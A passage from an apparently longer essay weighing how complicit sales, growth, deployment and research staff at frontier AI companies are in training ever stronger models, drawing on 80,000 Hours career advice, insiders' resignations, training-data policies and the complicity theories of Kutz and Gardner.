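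Clara Shih, who led Meta's work on AI for businesses, is a rare commercial executive who has publicly explained why she left. But the concern she describes in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job* (Newton, 2026) is that AI will soon displace workers in junior jobs. That harm comes from using finished models, and she might object to it even if training them were perfectly safe. Anthropic has studied its own sales staff, but *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) measures their output, reporting that each sales representative closed more deals as AI agents spread through the company.

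### The advice of 80,000 Hours

The career guide from 80,000 Hours is more specific about commercial jobs than any of this testimony. It recommends some jobs at frontier companies, such as safety research and protecting models from theft, because they can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. It groups sales, product, marketing, fundraising and most other business jobs with research that makes models more powerful, and advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust a company's leaders and structure enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

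In 2023, 80,000 Hours guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising jobs were "somewhat likely to be harmful" because they tended to add to hype and speed up progress. Its current list also includes sales, product, design, human resources and operations. Under this advice, a sales job is acceptable only if the employer is unusually good. That condition doesn't apply to security engineering, because it is better to protect even a reckless company's models from theft.

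80,000 Hours writes for people who already want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so its advice assumes much of what must be shown to establish the risk premise. The advice covers which jobs to avoid, but not how much blame someone deserves for taking one. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This connection could make the guide too favorable to these companies, but it is unlikely to explain why the guide tells readers to avoid most jobs there.

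80,000 Hours disagrees with applicants who argue that taking a job makes no difference if somebody else would do it anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do less. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent. Both points apply to sales. If the account executive sells $30 million a year and her replacement would have sold $25 million, her taking the job adds $5 million a year.

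### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and critics thought its listings contradicted its advice. One critic wrote to its staff in 2023 to object to listings for jobs that helped AI labs grow commercially, and published the objection about nine months later. One example was a technical product manager role at Anthropic, which involved prototyping products rapidly and learning how AI could solve users' problems. 80,000 Hours described the jobs on the board as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. The critic thought many readers would click straight through to an application without seeing any warning.

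Staff removed one of the jobs but defended the policy. They said working at a lab, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best career step for some readers. A junior employee may have little effect at first, but she learns how the industry works and meets people who can help her do something more useful later.

In a footnote, 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who defended capabilities jobs in a similar way. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add about 1/6,000 to the field's work. The adviser thought one person's training and connections would probably benefit safety by much more than that. But a six-thousandth of a very large harm can still be large, as in Kagan's argument about factory farming. 80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical jobs, but doesn't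 rule it out entirely.

The defence is also stronger for some commercial jobs than others. A product manager who learns how a company decides whether to release a model could take that knowledge to a regulator, while an account executive mostly learns how to sell software to large firms, which she could have learned almost anywhere.

After departures from OpenAI's safety team in 2024, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the company had been too manipulative and reckless for the job board to advertise its jobs. The person who ran the job board replied that it now listed only security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI, and that a listing was not an endorsement. Critics answered that readers would take it as one despite any disclaimer. In practice, 80,000 Hours had stopped defending commercial jobs at OpenAI, without accepting that a bad company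 makes every job there bad.

### Can sales make AI safer?

An account executive at Anthropic might go further and say that her work reduces the danger. Her reasoning would be that if other companies will build very powerful AI anyway, the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders, and that Anthropic couldn't stay there for long on investors' money alone, so her sales help keep it there.

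There is evidence that a careful company can influence its rivals. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's within about a year of its 2023 policy. But rumours about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot also helped push OpenAI into launching ChatGPT, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause.

Whether the defence works depends on how these effects compare. Suppose that Anthropic's sales, taken together, raise its chance of leading the field from 30% to 50%. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe is 8% if Anthropic leads and 10% if a rival does. The sales then lower the overall chance by 0.4 percentage points:

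**(50% − 30%) × (10% − 8%) = 0.4%**

If competition from a richer Anthropic makes every company hurry, and this adds half a point to the danger no matter which company leads, the sales do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows that for the sales to do more good than harm, Anthropic has to be so much more careful than its rivals that its lead reduces the danger by more than the extra haste adds.

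This defence can't cover every salesperson. An account executive at Anthropic and another at OpenAI can't both be right that their own company is the more careful one, though each could reasonably prefer their employer to some third company. A Gemini salesperson would find the defence especially hard to use, since Google could stay at the frontier without her sales.

Another defence is that revenue pays for safety research, much of which needs access to the strongest models. Almost any salesperson can say this, because every leading company now employs some safety researchers. But an extra dollar of revenue rarely goes to them alone. If a company spends a tenth of its extra money on safety, each dollar for safety comes with nine for everything else, so the defence holds only if the one dollar does more good than the nine do harm. It also requires the company to keep its promises about the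 money. OpenAI said publicly that it would give a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to 80,000 Hours, the team reportedly never got access to that computing power.

The research can also make the danger come sooner. Training models on human feedback helps developers control them, but 80,000 Hours thinks it has arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful. An account executive's sales of the more controllable model would help pay for the next one. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall. That supports doing the research, but it doesn't establish that selling models is a good way to pay for it.

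Revenue can also give a company influence over policy. Ministers listen to companies that matter to the economy, and a warning from a company that builds frontier models is harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner. 80,000 Hours credits AI companies with helping to bring about President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Anthropic's success in 2026 didn't stop the Pentagon from designating it a supply-chain risk.

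This defence succeeds only if a company uses its influence to make AI safer and not merely to protect itself. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, because a rule that reduces risk may also burden smaller competitors. An account executive has no say in which policies her company supports. If it changes its position on a law next year, the customers she signed this year will strengthen its case for the new position too.

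### A researcher's 25% chance of a horrible mistake

A capabilities researcher at Anthropic made a similar defence in an online discussion about the morality of working at AI laboratories. The researcher said that the job reduced existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it was "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world" at about 25%.

This estimate implies something about how much good the work must do. If there is a 75% chance of a benefit *B* and a 25% chance of a harm *H*, the work does more good than harm on average only if

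**0.75 × B > 0.25 × H, or B > H ÷ 3**

If the harm would be a catastrophe, the benefit has to be at least a third as great. The researcher may believe it is, since helping to prevent extinction would be an enormous benefit. But even if the benefit outweighs the harm on average, the gamble may still be unfair to the people who would suffer if it failed, because they never agreed to it. On a duty-based view of ethics, their lack of consent could make the gamble wrong even at much better odds.

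The researcher also argued that people who don't believe a laboratory does the harm critics allege usually break no moral duty by taking a job there. In the researcher's view, most of these people range from ordinary people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled ones. One critic replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to have cheated its customers should help to put things right. Another pointed out that staff at AI companies can hardly claim ignorance when their chief executives have warned of the danger.

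The researcher then conceded that it was reasonable to accuse many laboratory staff of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious moral failing. That brings the two sides close to the view of Lepora and Goodin, who excuse a contributor's ignorance only if it isn't her own fault. An account executive who has read the arguments on both sides and honestly rejects the critics' case has a better excuse than one who has avoided reading them because she likes her job.

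She can't use the researcher's defence at every employer, though. The researcher thought that capabilities work at other laboratories was probably quite bad for the world. The researcher also thought that most jobs at OpenAI or Meta AI, presumably including sales, were probably somewhat wrong even for people who doubt that AI threatens humanity, but considered taking one a sign of mediocre ethics, not wickedness.

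### People who left

Other insiders decided to leave. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement is some of the most relevant testimony about deployment pressure because it describes a company that favoured commercial work over his own. But because his team competed with product teams for computing power, he saw the conflict from one side. He soon joined Anthropic and was still there when he signed the July statement, so he evidently objected to OpenAI's priorities rather than to working at a frontier company.

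Zoë Hitzig's resignation is the closest to growth work. An economist, she spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how models were built and priced, and left in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Writing in the New York Times, she accepted that AI is expensive to run and that advertising isn't wrong in itself. But she feared that OpenAI would come to depend on the money and then have a strong incentive to override its own rules about how to treat users, who tell the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages. If she is right, a growth manager who makes advertising succeed also makes it harder for OpenAI to keep those rules. However, she was predicting the effect of incentives before most users had seen an advertisement.

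Researchers have also resigned from Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left in the same month as Hitzig and said that his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement weeks earlier, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

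Coxon's testimony is a problem for anyone who defends sales work at Anthropic on the grounds that the company is more careful. He spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his view that both companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety. He gave up a well-paid job to say so, which suggests that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right, since many colleagues with the same experience stayed.

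None of these four people worked in sales. Their resignations show that some insiders thought commercial or competitive aims were taking priority, but not whether the staff who pursued those aims agreed.

### Critics who reject the whole industry

Some outsiders would advise against joining any of these companies. Software engineers often ask one critic whether they should work at a frontier laboratory. The critic always says no and expects such work to be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". In the critic's view, the laboratories mainly produce research that brings dangerous machines closer, and most of their safety work only serves as an excuse for the rest. The critic also thinks a new employee cannot expect to steer the company, because she would first have to win influence and then use it against the company's financial interests.

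This critic was writing about engineers, but the argument is at least as awkward for sales staff. An account executive who accepts that her company is making a catastrophe more likely cannot hope, as a safety researcher can, that her discoveries will outweigh the harm the company does.

Other critics want the public to treat all AI work as shameful, as many people treat work for tobacco companies, so that the industry finds it harder to raise money and recruit. If sales candidates turned down jobs because their friends disapproved, laboratories might grow more slowly, whether or not those candidates would have been complicit. Critics who want to discourage recruitment therefore have a reason to conflate whether a stigma is useful with whether an account executive deserves it.

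The best-known recent attack was on Anthropic alone. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signers within a week.

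The signers don't agree on why frontier AI is objectionable, or even on whether it is. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners among the signers, along with Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who also signed, runs an institute that wants such development to stop. They can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical without agreeing that training frontier models is wrong. Some signers also lead other AI companies and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence for the risk premise.

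The words about branding matter more here because they describe what marketers and salespeople do. If an account executive tells a bank that Anthropic is the safe choice and knows this is misleading, she deceives the bank herself. She would be responsible for that even if her sales never paid for any chips. But the signers say Anthropic uses the same message to attract employees, so an account executive who joined because she believed it may have been deceived too.

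### What staff who stay can do

An employee with doubts can raise them inside the company. 80,000 Hours advises her to choose the most important issues and do her job well, because managers listen more to good performers. It also suggests keeping friends outside the company, so that she doesn't only talk to people whose income depends on its success. One person can help act as the conscience of a small company, but this is harder at one with more than 5,000 employees.

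Critics doubt that insiders can do much by revealing secrets, because companies restrict the most sensitive information to senior researchers and an employee who speaks out may lose access to it. An account executive would probably never see a dangerous test result, but she would see what her managers promise customers and when they press for an earlier launch. Little public testimony about frontier companies covers either subject, so hers could be unusually valuable.

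She can also refuse particular accounts. If a customer plans to use the model for something harmful, refusing keeps her from taking part and may make a manager reconsider. It has little effect on the training of the next model, since a colleague can take the customer and she will probably sell to somebody else. She might do more by changing the terms of the contracts she signs. She could avoid pushing customers to commit to minimum spending over several years, which makes it safer for her company to order more computing power. She could also ask for terms that let her company replace an unsafe model quickly. Both changes would probably reduce her commission.

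Many staff plan to give money away. An account executive who gives away a tenth of her pay donates $29,000 to $38,000 a year. That could pay for useful safety work, but her company may keep $8.5 million from one large contract, more than 200 times as much. To make up for the contract by donating, she would have to find a charity that does far more good with each dollar than her company does harm. Shares could let her give much more, but the cause she supports would then also benefit from the company's success.

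Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has called earning money from capabilities work in order to donate it "even more reprehensible" than stealing from customers for charity. Another commenter on Eevee's post objected that such strong language made no sense when nobody could be sure the work was harmful. Habryka then said that the average capabilities researcher causes less harm than a large fraud, but that both still deserve a strong response. His comparison assumes that the work endangers humanity, and if it doesn't, an account executive who gives away much of her income is simply generous.

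80,000 Hours tells everyone at these companies to be ready to leave, and in 2023 it suggested that people in any career try to save enough to live on for six to twelve months. Savings also help employees who stay, because someone who can afford to lose her job can refuse an order more easily. A sales representative's resignation may reduce sales less than it once did. Each representative at Anthropic now closes more deals with the help of AI agents, so the remaining staff may be able to take over many of the customers of a colleague who leaves.

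## Commercial and capabilities staff compared on the same tests

Most critics of frontier training blame the researchers first. To judge whether an account executive deserves less blame than they do, it helps to compare particular people at one company. Suppose that four people work at Anthropic:

- The account executive sells Claude to large firms.
- The growth manager is a product manager who runs A/B tests to attract and keep users of Claude Code.
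- The deployment engineer builds software around the models inside customers' businesses.
- The researcher designs training runs.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, another job advertisement, describes the kind of work the researcher does. His team trains the models that Anthropic sells. He runs experiments to make training faster and the models better, tracks down faults in hardware and software, and may have to work weekends when something breaks during a launch.

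The comparison assumes, as many people would not, that training ever stronger models is wrong.

| | Account executive | Growth manager | Deployment engineer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Money, occasionally data | Money, users' chats and ratings | Money, reports of where models fail | Better and cheaper training |
| Other people's decisions before training | About three | About three | About two | One or none |
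| Knowledge beyond the general warnings | What customers plan to do | How people use the product | How models fail at real work | What the next model may be able to do |
| Purpose | More revenue | More users | Models that work for customers | Stronger models |
| Power to change the outcome | Very little | Some over products | Some over one customer's system | Some over how a run goes, little over whether it happens |

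### Money and research as contributions

On a rough calculation, the researcher may not contribute much more to training than the account executive does. Suppose the account executive sells $30 million a year. At a gross margin of 85%, that leaves about $25.5 million after the cost of serving her customers. Anthropic's research computing cost about $7.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on the estimates given earlier, or nearly $30 billion a year. If final training runs take a quarter of that, they cost about $7.4 billion a year. A researcher who makes them 0.35% more efficient saves about $26 million, close to what the account executive's sales bring in after costs.

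Both figures are rough, and a good researcher might find a much larger saving, or share the credit for a small one with twenty colleagues. The main difference is that the researcher's contribution can last longer, because a better training method can make every later run cheaper too, while a year's payments from a customer buy a fixed amount of computing.

### How chats, ratings and requests enter training

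The calculation counts only the money that commercial staff supply. Some of them also influence what models can do, because the users they bring in provide training material.

Conversations are a product's most direct source of training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out or use Temporary Chat. OpenAI first removes some personal information. The conversations contain real tasks that researchers might not think to invent.

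Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement for consumers in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets it train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max plans if the user allows it. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic had previously trained on these chats only if users opted in, but could now do so unless they opted out, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms of service.

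Anthropic told users that their data would improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning. It also wanted the data to help detect scams and abuse, so some of it makes models safer. If users agree to training, the company keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days.

The change includes Claude Code when people use it through a consumer plan, so it affects the growth manager's work. If one of his tests brought in 100,000 subscribers and 60% of them allowed training, Anthropic would gain the subscriptions and its researchers could learn from 60,000 more people's coding sessions. Someone also has to design the screen where people make this choice. If new wording raised the proportion to 70%, Anthropic could train on the work of another 10,000 people without selling any more subscriptions. These percentages are invented, since Anthropic doesn't say how many users agree.

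Neither company trains on business customers' chats or code by default, so a typical contract that an account executive signs brings in no training data. But Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme in which a firm can volunteer its Claude Code sessions for training. Firms that pay in advance can join through their account settings, while those that pay by invoice have to ask their account executive whether they are eligible. If a bank with 5,000 programmers joins, the setting applies to all of them, and Anthropic can keep their shared sessions for up to two years, even if the bank leaves. An account executive who encouraged the bank to join would be directly helping to supply training data. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many firms have joined or whether it asks sales staff to promote the scheme.

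Either kind of customer can provide ratings. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* allows training on material that a business user reports with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such ratings can become part of the reward that shapes a model's answers, as they did in the GPT-4o update.

The account executive passes customers' feature requests on to product teams, but the effect of these requests is less certain. If several law firms complain that Claude can't read a whole case file, a product manager may ask for a model that handles longer documents. The researcher's duties include adding such abilities to the training code, though Anthropic doesn't say that customers asked for any of them.

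The deployment engineer's reports are more likely to influence training. OpenAI wants them to reach its researchers, while Anthropic, which lists the job under Sales, asks only for insights that help its product and engineering teams. An Anthropic engineer's knowledge could still be useful to researchers. Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was hiring people to build realistic environments in which models practise long tasks, and an engineer who has watched Claude lose track of an insurance claim halfway through could help them choose which tasks to include.

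| Commercial work | What can reach training besides money |
|---|---|
| Growth and marketing for consumer plans | Chats, coding sessions and ratings, unless users opt out |
| Sales to large firms | Requests for features, and coding sessions if the firm agrees |
| Deployment at customers | Reports of failures and ideas for tests, but not customers' data by default |
| Billing, contract renewals and advertising sales | Nothing in these companies' descriptions |

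The claim that commercial staff don't contribute to capabilities is therefore false for much of the growth team and doubtful for deployment engineers. It is nearly true for an account executive whose customers don't share their data. How much this matters depends on how much the material improves the models, and neither company publishes an estimate of that.

### Decisions by other people

The account executive's sales can pay for a training run only after a customer signs, executives decide how much to spend on research, and research leaders choose what to train. To affect a run, the deployment engineer's report of a failure only needs somebody in research to act on it and somebody to approve the run.

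Counting decisions can mislead, though. If each of the account executive's three decisions has a 95% chance of leading toward training, the chance that all three do is 86%. If researchers act on only 30% of the engineer's reports, the chance that any given report leads to training is below 30%, even though fewer people have to agree. Companies spend money on computing more dependably than they act on suggestions, so the account executive's longer chain of decisions may also be more reliable.

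Gardner denied that another person's freedom breaks the causal chain. If I pay a man to kill my enemy, he may change his mind, but causally that is like the wind changing after I throw a ball. If he goes through with it, I caused the death through him, although only he is the killer. On this view, the decisions of executives and research leaders don't in themselves make the account executive's contribution small.

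The researcher's entry in the table is the hardest to settle. Once executives approve a run, he and his colleagues carry it out, so he may be committing the wrong himself, much as Lepora and Goodin said of the Dresden pilots. But if the company as a whole is the wrongdoer, Gardner would call him an accomplice too, and he would differ from the account executive only in how and how much he contributes.

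### Knowledge and purpose

All four have heard that frontier AI may be dangerous, if only because their chief executive has said so. Anthropic also asks applicants for the researcher's job to care about AI's effects on society. The researcher is more likely than the others to know what the next model can do before the public does, so he has less excuse for ignoring signs that it is dangerous.

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that people are responsible for the uses of AI that they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they thought of them. They write about civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict, and they apply this standard to those who deploy and buy systems as well as those who design them. Under this standard, sales staff can be more responsible than researchers. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson counted ten openings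 for government sales at Anthropic, two of them for national security. Someone in one of those two jobs can foresee military uses much better than a researcher who diagnoses chip failures.

Trusilo and Danks think people can reduce their responsibility by making a harmful use less likely. They recommend testing a system's capabilities from several points of view, putting a hidden mark in the model's weights, and monitoring how customers use the system in conflicts. The researcher can help with the first two. The account executive has no access to the weights, but she knows her customers, so monitoring is the only measure where she has an advantage.

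The four differ more in purpose than in knowledge. None of them wants to endanger anyone, but the researcher intends to train a stronger model because that is his job. If training it is wrong, he intends the wrongful act. The account executive intends to close a sale and may only foresee that the money will pay for training.

*Causeless complicity* (Kutz 2007) describes a disagreement in criminal law over this difference. In Britain and the Commonwealth, someone who knows she is helping another person commit a crime can be an accomplice. The usual American rule also requires her to intend to help. Training a model isn't a crime, but moral versions of the two rules give different results for the account executive. Under the first, she is complicit if she knows what the revenue pays for, while under the second she must also be selling partly to make the next model possible.

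Pay complicates the second rule. According to the advertisements, the growth manager, the deployment engineer and the researcher are all paid partly in shares or options. An employee whose shares will be worth much more if the next model succeeds has a reason to hope that the company trains it. Hoping for something isn't the same as working to bring it about, but a growth manager who wants his shares to rise and knows what would raise them comes close to having the required purpose.

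### Power to change the outcome

Neither a salesperson nor a researcher can stop a training run. The researcher can report a fault that delays it or argue for another experiment, but executives decide whether it goes ahead. A growth manager may have more influence than a researcher over when the finished model reaches the public and in what form.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about ethics work in technology companies, most of them current or former ethics staff. Colleagues generally welcomed the ethics staff's aims, but managers gave ethics staff little authority and few resources. Companies organised work around product launches and rewarded measurable results, which put ethics staff at a disadvantage because it is hard to count harms that didn't happen. Concerns that might have delayed a launch often risked going unaddressed.

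A growth manager's work fits this system. He can show that a new version brought back 2% more users, while a colleague who finds it manipulative may have no number to support the objection. But Ali and colleagues did not compare product managers with researchers. Many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined to talk, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements, and those who agreed may have been more frustrated than the rest.

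### Less complicit, equally complicit or more

Some people would argue that commercial staff are less complicit because their help is remote and general. If Anthropic promised never to train another model and only sold the ones it had, an account executive could keep doing the same job, at least for a while, but a researcher's job would disappear. An electricity company also makes training possible, and few people would blame its staff as much as the researchers. This argument is strong for the account executive, but it is weaker for a growth manager whose users supply training data, and it doesn't apply to a salesperson who wins customers by promising them features of the next model.

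Others would call the two groups equally complicit because training needs money as much as research. A company can substitute one for the other, since more money buys more chips and better methods reduce the number needed. Anthropic's pay suggests that it values the jobs similarly. It offers the account executive $290,000 to $380,000 including commission, the growth manager a base salary of $275,000 to $305,000, and the researcher a base salary of £250,000 to £435,000. These figures are weak evidence of how much each job contributes to training, because they exclude most stock compensation and pay depends partly on how rare a skill is.

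The argument for equality works better for departments than for individuals. Training would stop almost at once if all the researchers left, while Anthropic could continue on its reserves for more than a year, but not indefinitely, if all the customers left. It therefore needs both departments in the long run, but their members don't necessarily contribute equally. If a company had 300 researchers and 1,500 salespeople, losing one researcher might delay a training run more than losing one salesperson would.

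Someone on the commercial side can also be more complicit than someone in research. Suppose a head of product promises large customers a new model by March and persuades the chief executive to shorten the safety tests to meet the date. Meanwhile, a researcher six months into his first job maintains the screens that show whether the chips are running. Although only the researcher works on training, the head of product changed what the company did, and he almost certainly didn't.

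A defender of the head of product could reply that she hurried a release, whereas the alleged wrong is training the model. This defence is weak if the danger comes mainly from releasing models, but stronger if a dangerous model can cause a catastrophe before anyone releases it. Even then, a promised release date affects how long the researchers have to train the model and what they can try, so her part in the release isn't entirely separate from the training.

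### How Kutz and Gardner would rank them

The ranking also depends on whether complicity is mainly about joining in or about helping. Kutz stresses joining in. Anthropic opens its advertisements by describing a shared project, calling its staff "researchers, engineers, policy experts, and business leaders working together to build beneficial AI systems". An account executive who sees her job that way has joined the project as fully as the researcher has.

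Kutz argues that help can make someone an accomplice even if it makes no difference. He discusses a New Zealander named Larkin, who overheard some men at a party planning to rob a liquor store and went to keep watch outside without telling them. The appeal court held that he wasn't an accomplice to the burglary because it was already over when he arrived. Kutz thinks he would have been one if he had arrived in time, even if he had never needed to shout a warning. The same goes for someone who offers money that a criminal may need if his own runs out. An account executive whose company has large reserves is in a similar position.

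Suppose an account executive who believes in her company's mission spends a year trying to win a bank's business, but the bank signs with OpenAI instead. Meanwhile, a bored researcher at her company, who cares only about the puzzle, makes a change that speeds up the next training run. Kutz could hold them both accountable and might judge her more harshly, since she was more committed to the project. Gardner would clear her of complicity because her attempt failed, but not the researcher, because his change helped regardless of his boredom. If the bank had signed with her company and its payments had gone towards chips, she would be an accomplice on Gardner's account too, but through a longer causal chain than the researcher's.

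Seniority matters on both accounts. Senior staff help to make the company's plans as well as taking part in them, so on Kutz's account they have a harder time saying that the wrong belongs to a project they never joined. Gardner (2008) argued in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* that accomplices contribute in different ways. Elsewhere, he distinguished people who assist a wrong that would have happened anyway from people who cause someone to commit it. Junior staff in any department can usually only assist, but a chief revenue officer who persuades the board to order another data centre may cause it to do something it would not otherwise have done.

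Sales staff gain influence long before they reach that level. Anthropic expects account executives for its most important start-up customers to argue for those customers' needs at the highest levels of the company, and it has the managers of its account executives work closely with research, product and marketing. A researcher probably contributes more to training than a salesperson of the same rank. But a head of sales is likely to be more complicit than a junior researcher, and a head of training more than either, so a critic can't rank people's complicity by department alone.

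### Customers, shareholders and support staff

If supplying money makes the account executive complicit, it is hard to exclude her customers, who provide all the money she brings in. The $8.5 million left from a $10 million contract can be attributed to the person at the bank who signed the contract as well as to the person who sold it. Consumers who allow training on their chats give the company data as well as money, which most account executives don't.

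Investors who bought new shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026 gave it money without using any of its computing power, so each dollar added more to its research budget than a dollar from a customer. Someone who bought shares from another investor the next day paid that investor, and Anthropic got nothing directly.

Gardner mentions companies that profit from cheap roads and railways built by slaves. They may do wrong by taking advantage of an earlier wrong, but he sets such cases aside because the companies don't help to bring that wrong about. A customer could likewise say that she didn't help to create the model she bought, since the company had already trained it. But this excuse fails for the next model, because her payment can help to fund its training.

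Support staff raise the opposite difficulty, because they may bring in no money but still keep the company running. They also differ greatly. A cook feeds researchers and salespeople alike, while a recruiter who finds a researcher may do more for the next training run than an account executive does in a year. Kutz discusses the American government lawyers who wrote memos after 2001 arguing that laws against torture did not protect certain detainees. He thinks the abuse taints them morally because their work was designed to make it easier, even though much of it would probably have happened without them and most of them didn't set the policy. By that reasoning, a company lawyer who found a way around a rule on safety testing would be more complicit than one who reviewed the office lease.

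Almost anything one person does can help another, as Kutz observes, and criminal law avoids making everyone an accomplice mainly by making liability depend on what the helper knew and intended. That test excuses most customers. Someone who pays $20 a month for help with her emails has probably never thought about training runs. She also pays very little, since it would take a year's payments from 125,000 such subscribers to equal the account executive's $30 million in sales.

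Neither reason excuses the buyer at the bank. She may have read the same warnings as the account executive, and Trusilo and Danks include people who procure AI systems among those who can foresee how others will use them. She also signs the same contract. The account executive signs several each year, and her employer pays her to find more, so over a career she contributes more than any one buyer. But for a single contract, the only clear difference is that the account executive works for the company that trains the models. Kutz can treat that difference as important because the account executive has joined the project and the buyer hasn't. A critic who argues only that sales pay for training doesn't have that reason to blame the account executive more than her customer.
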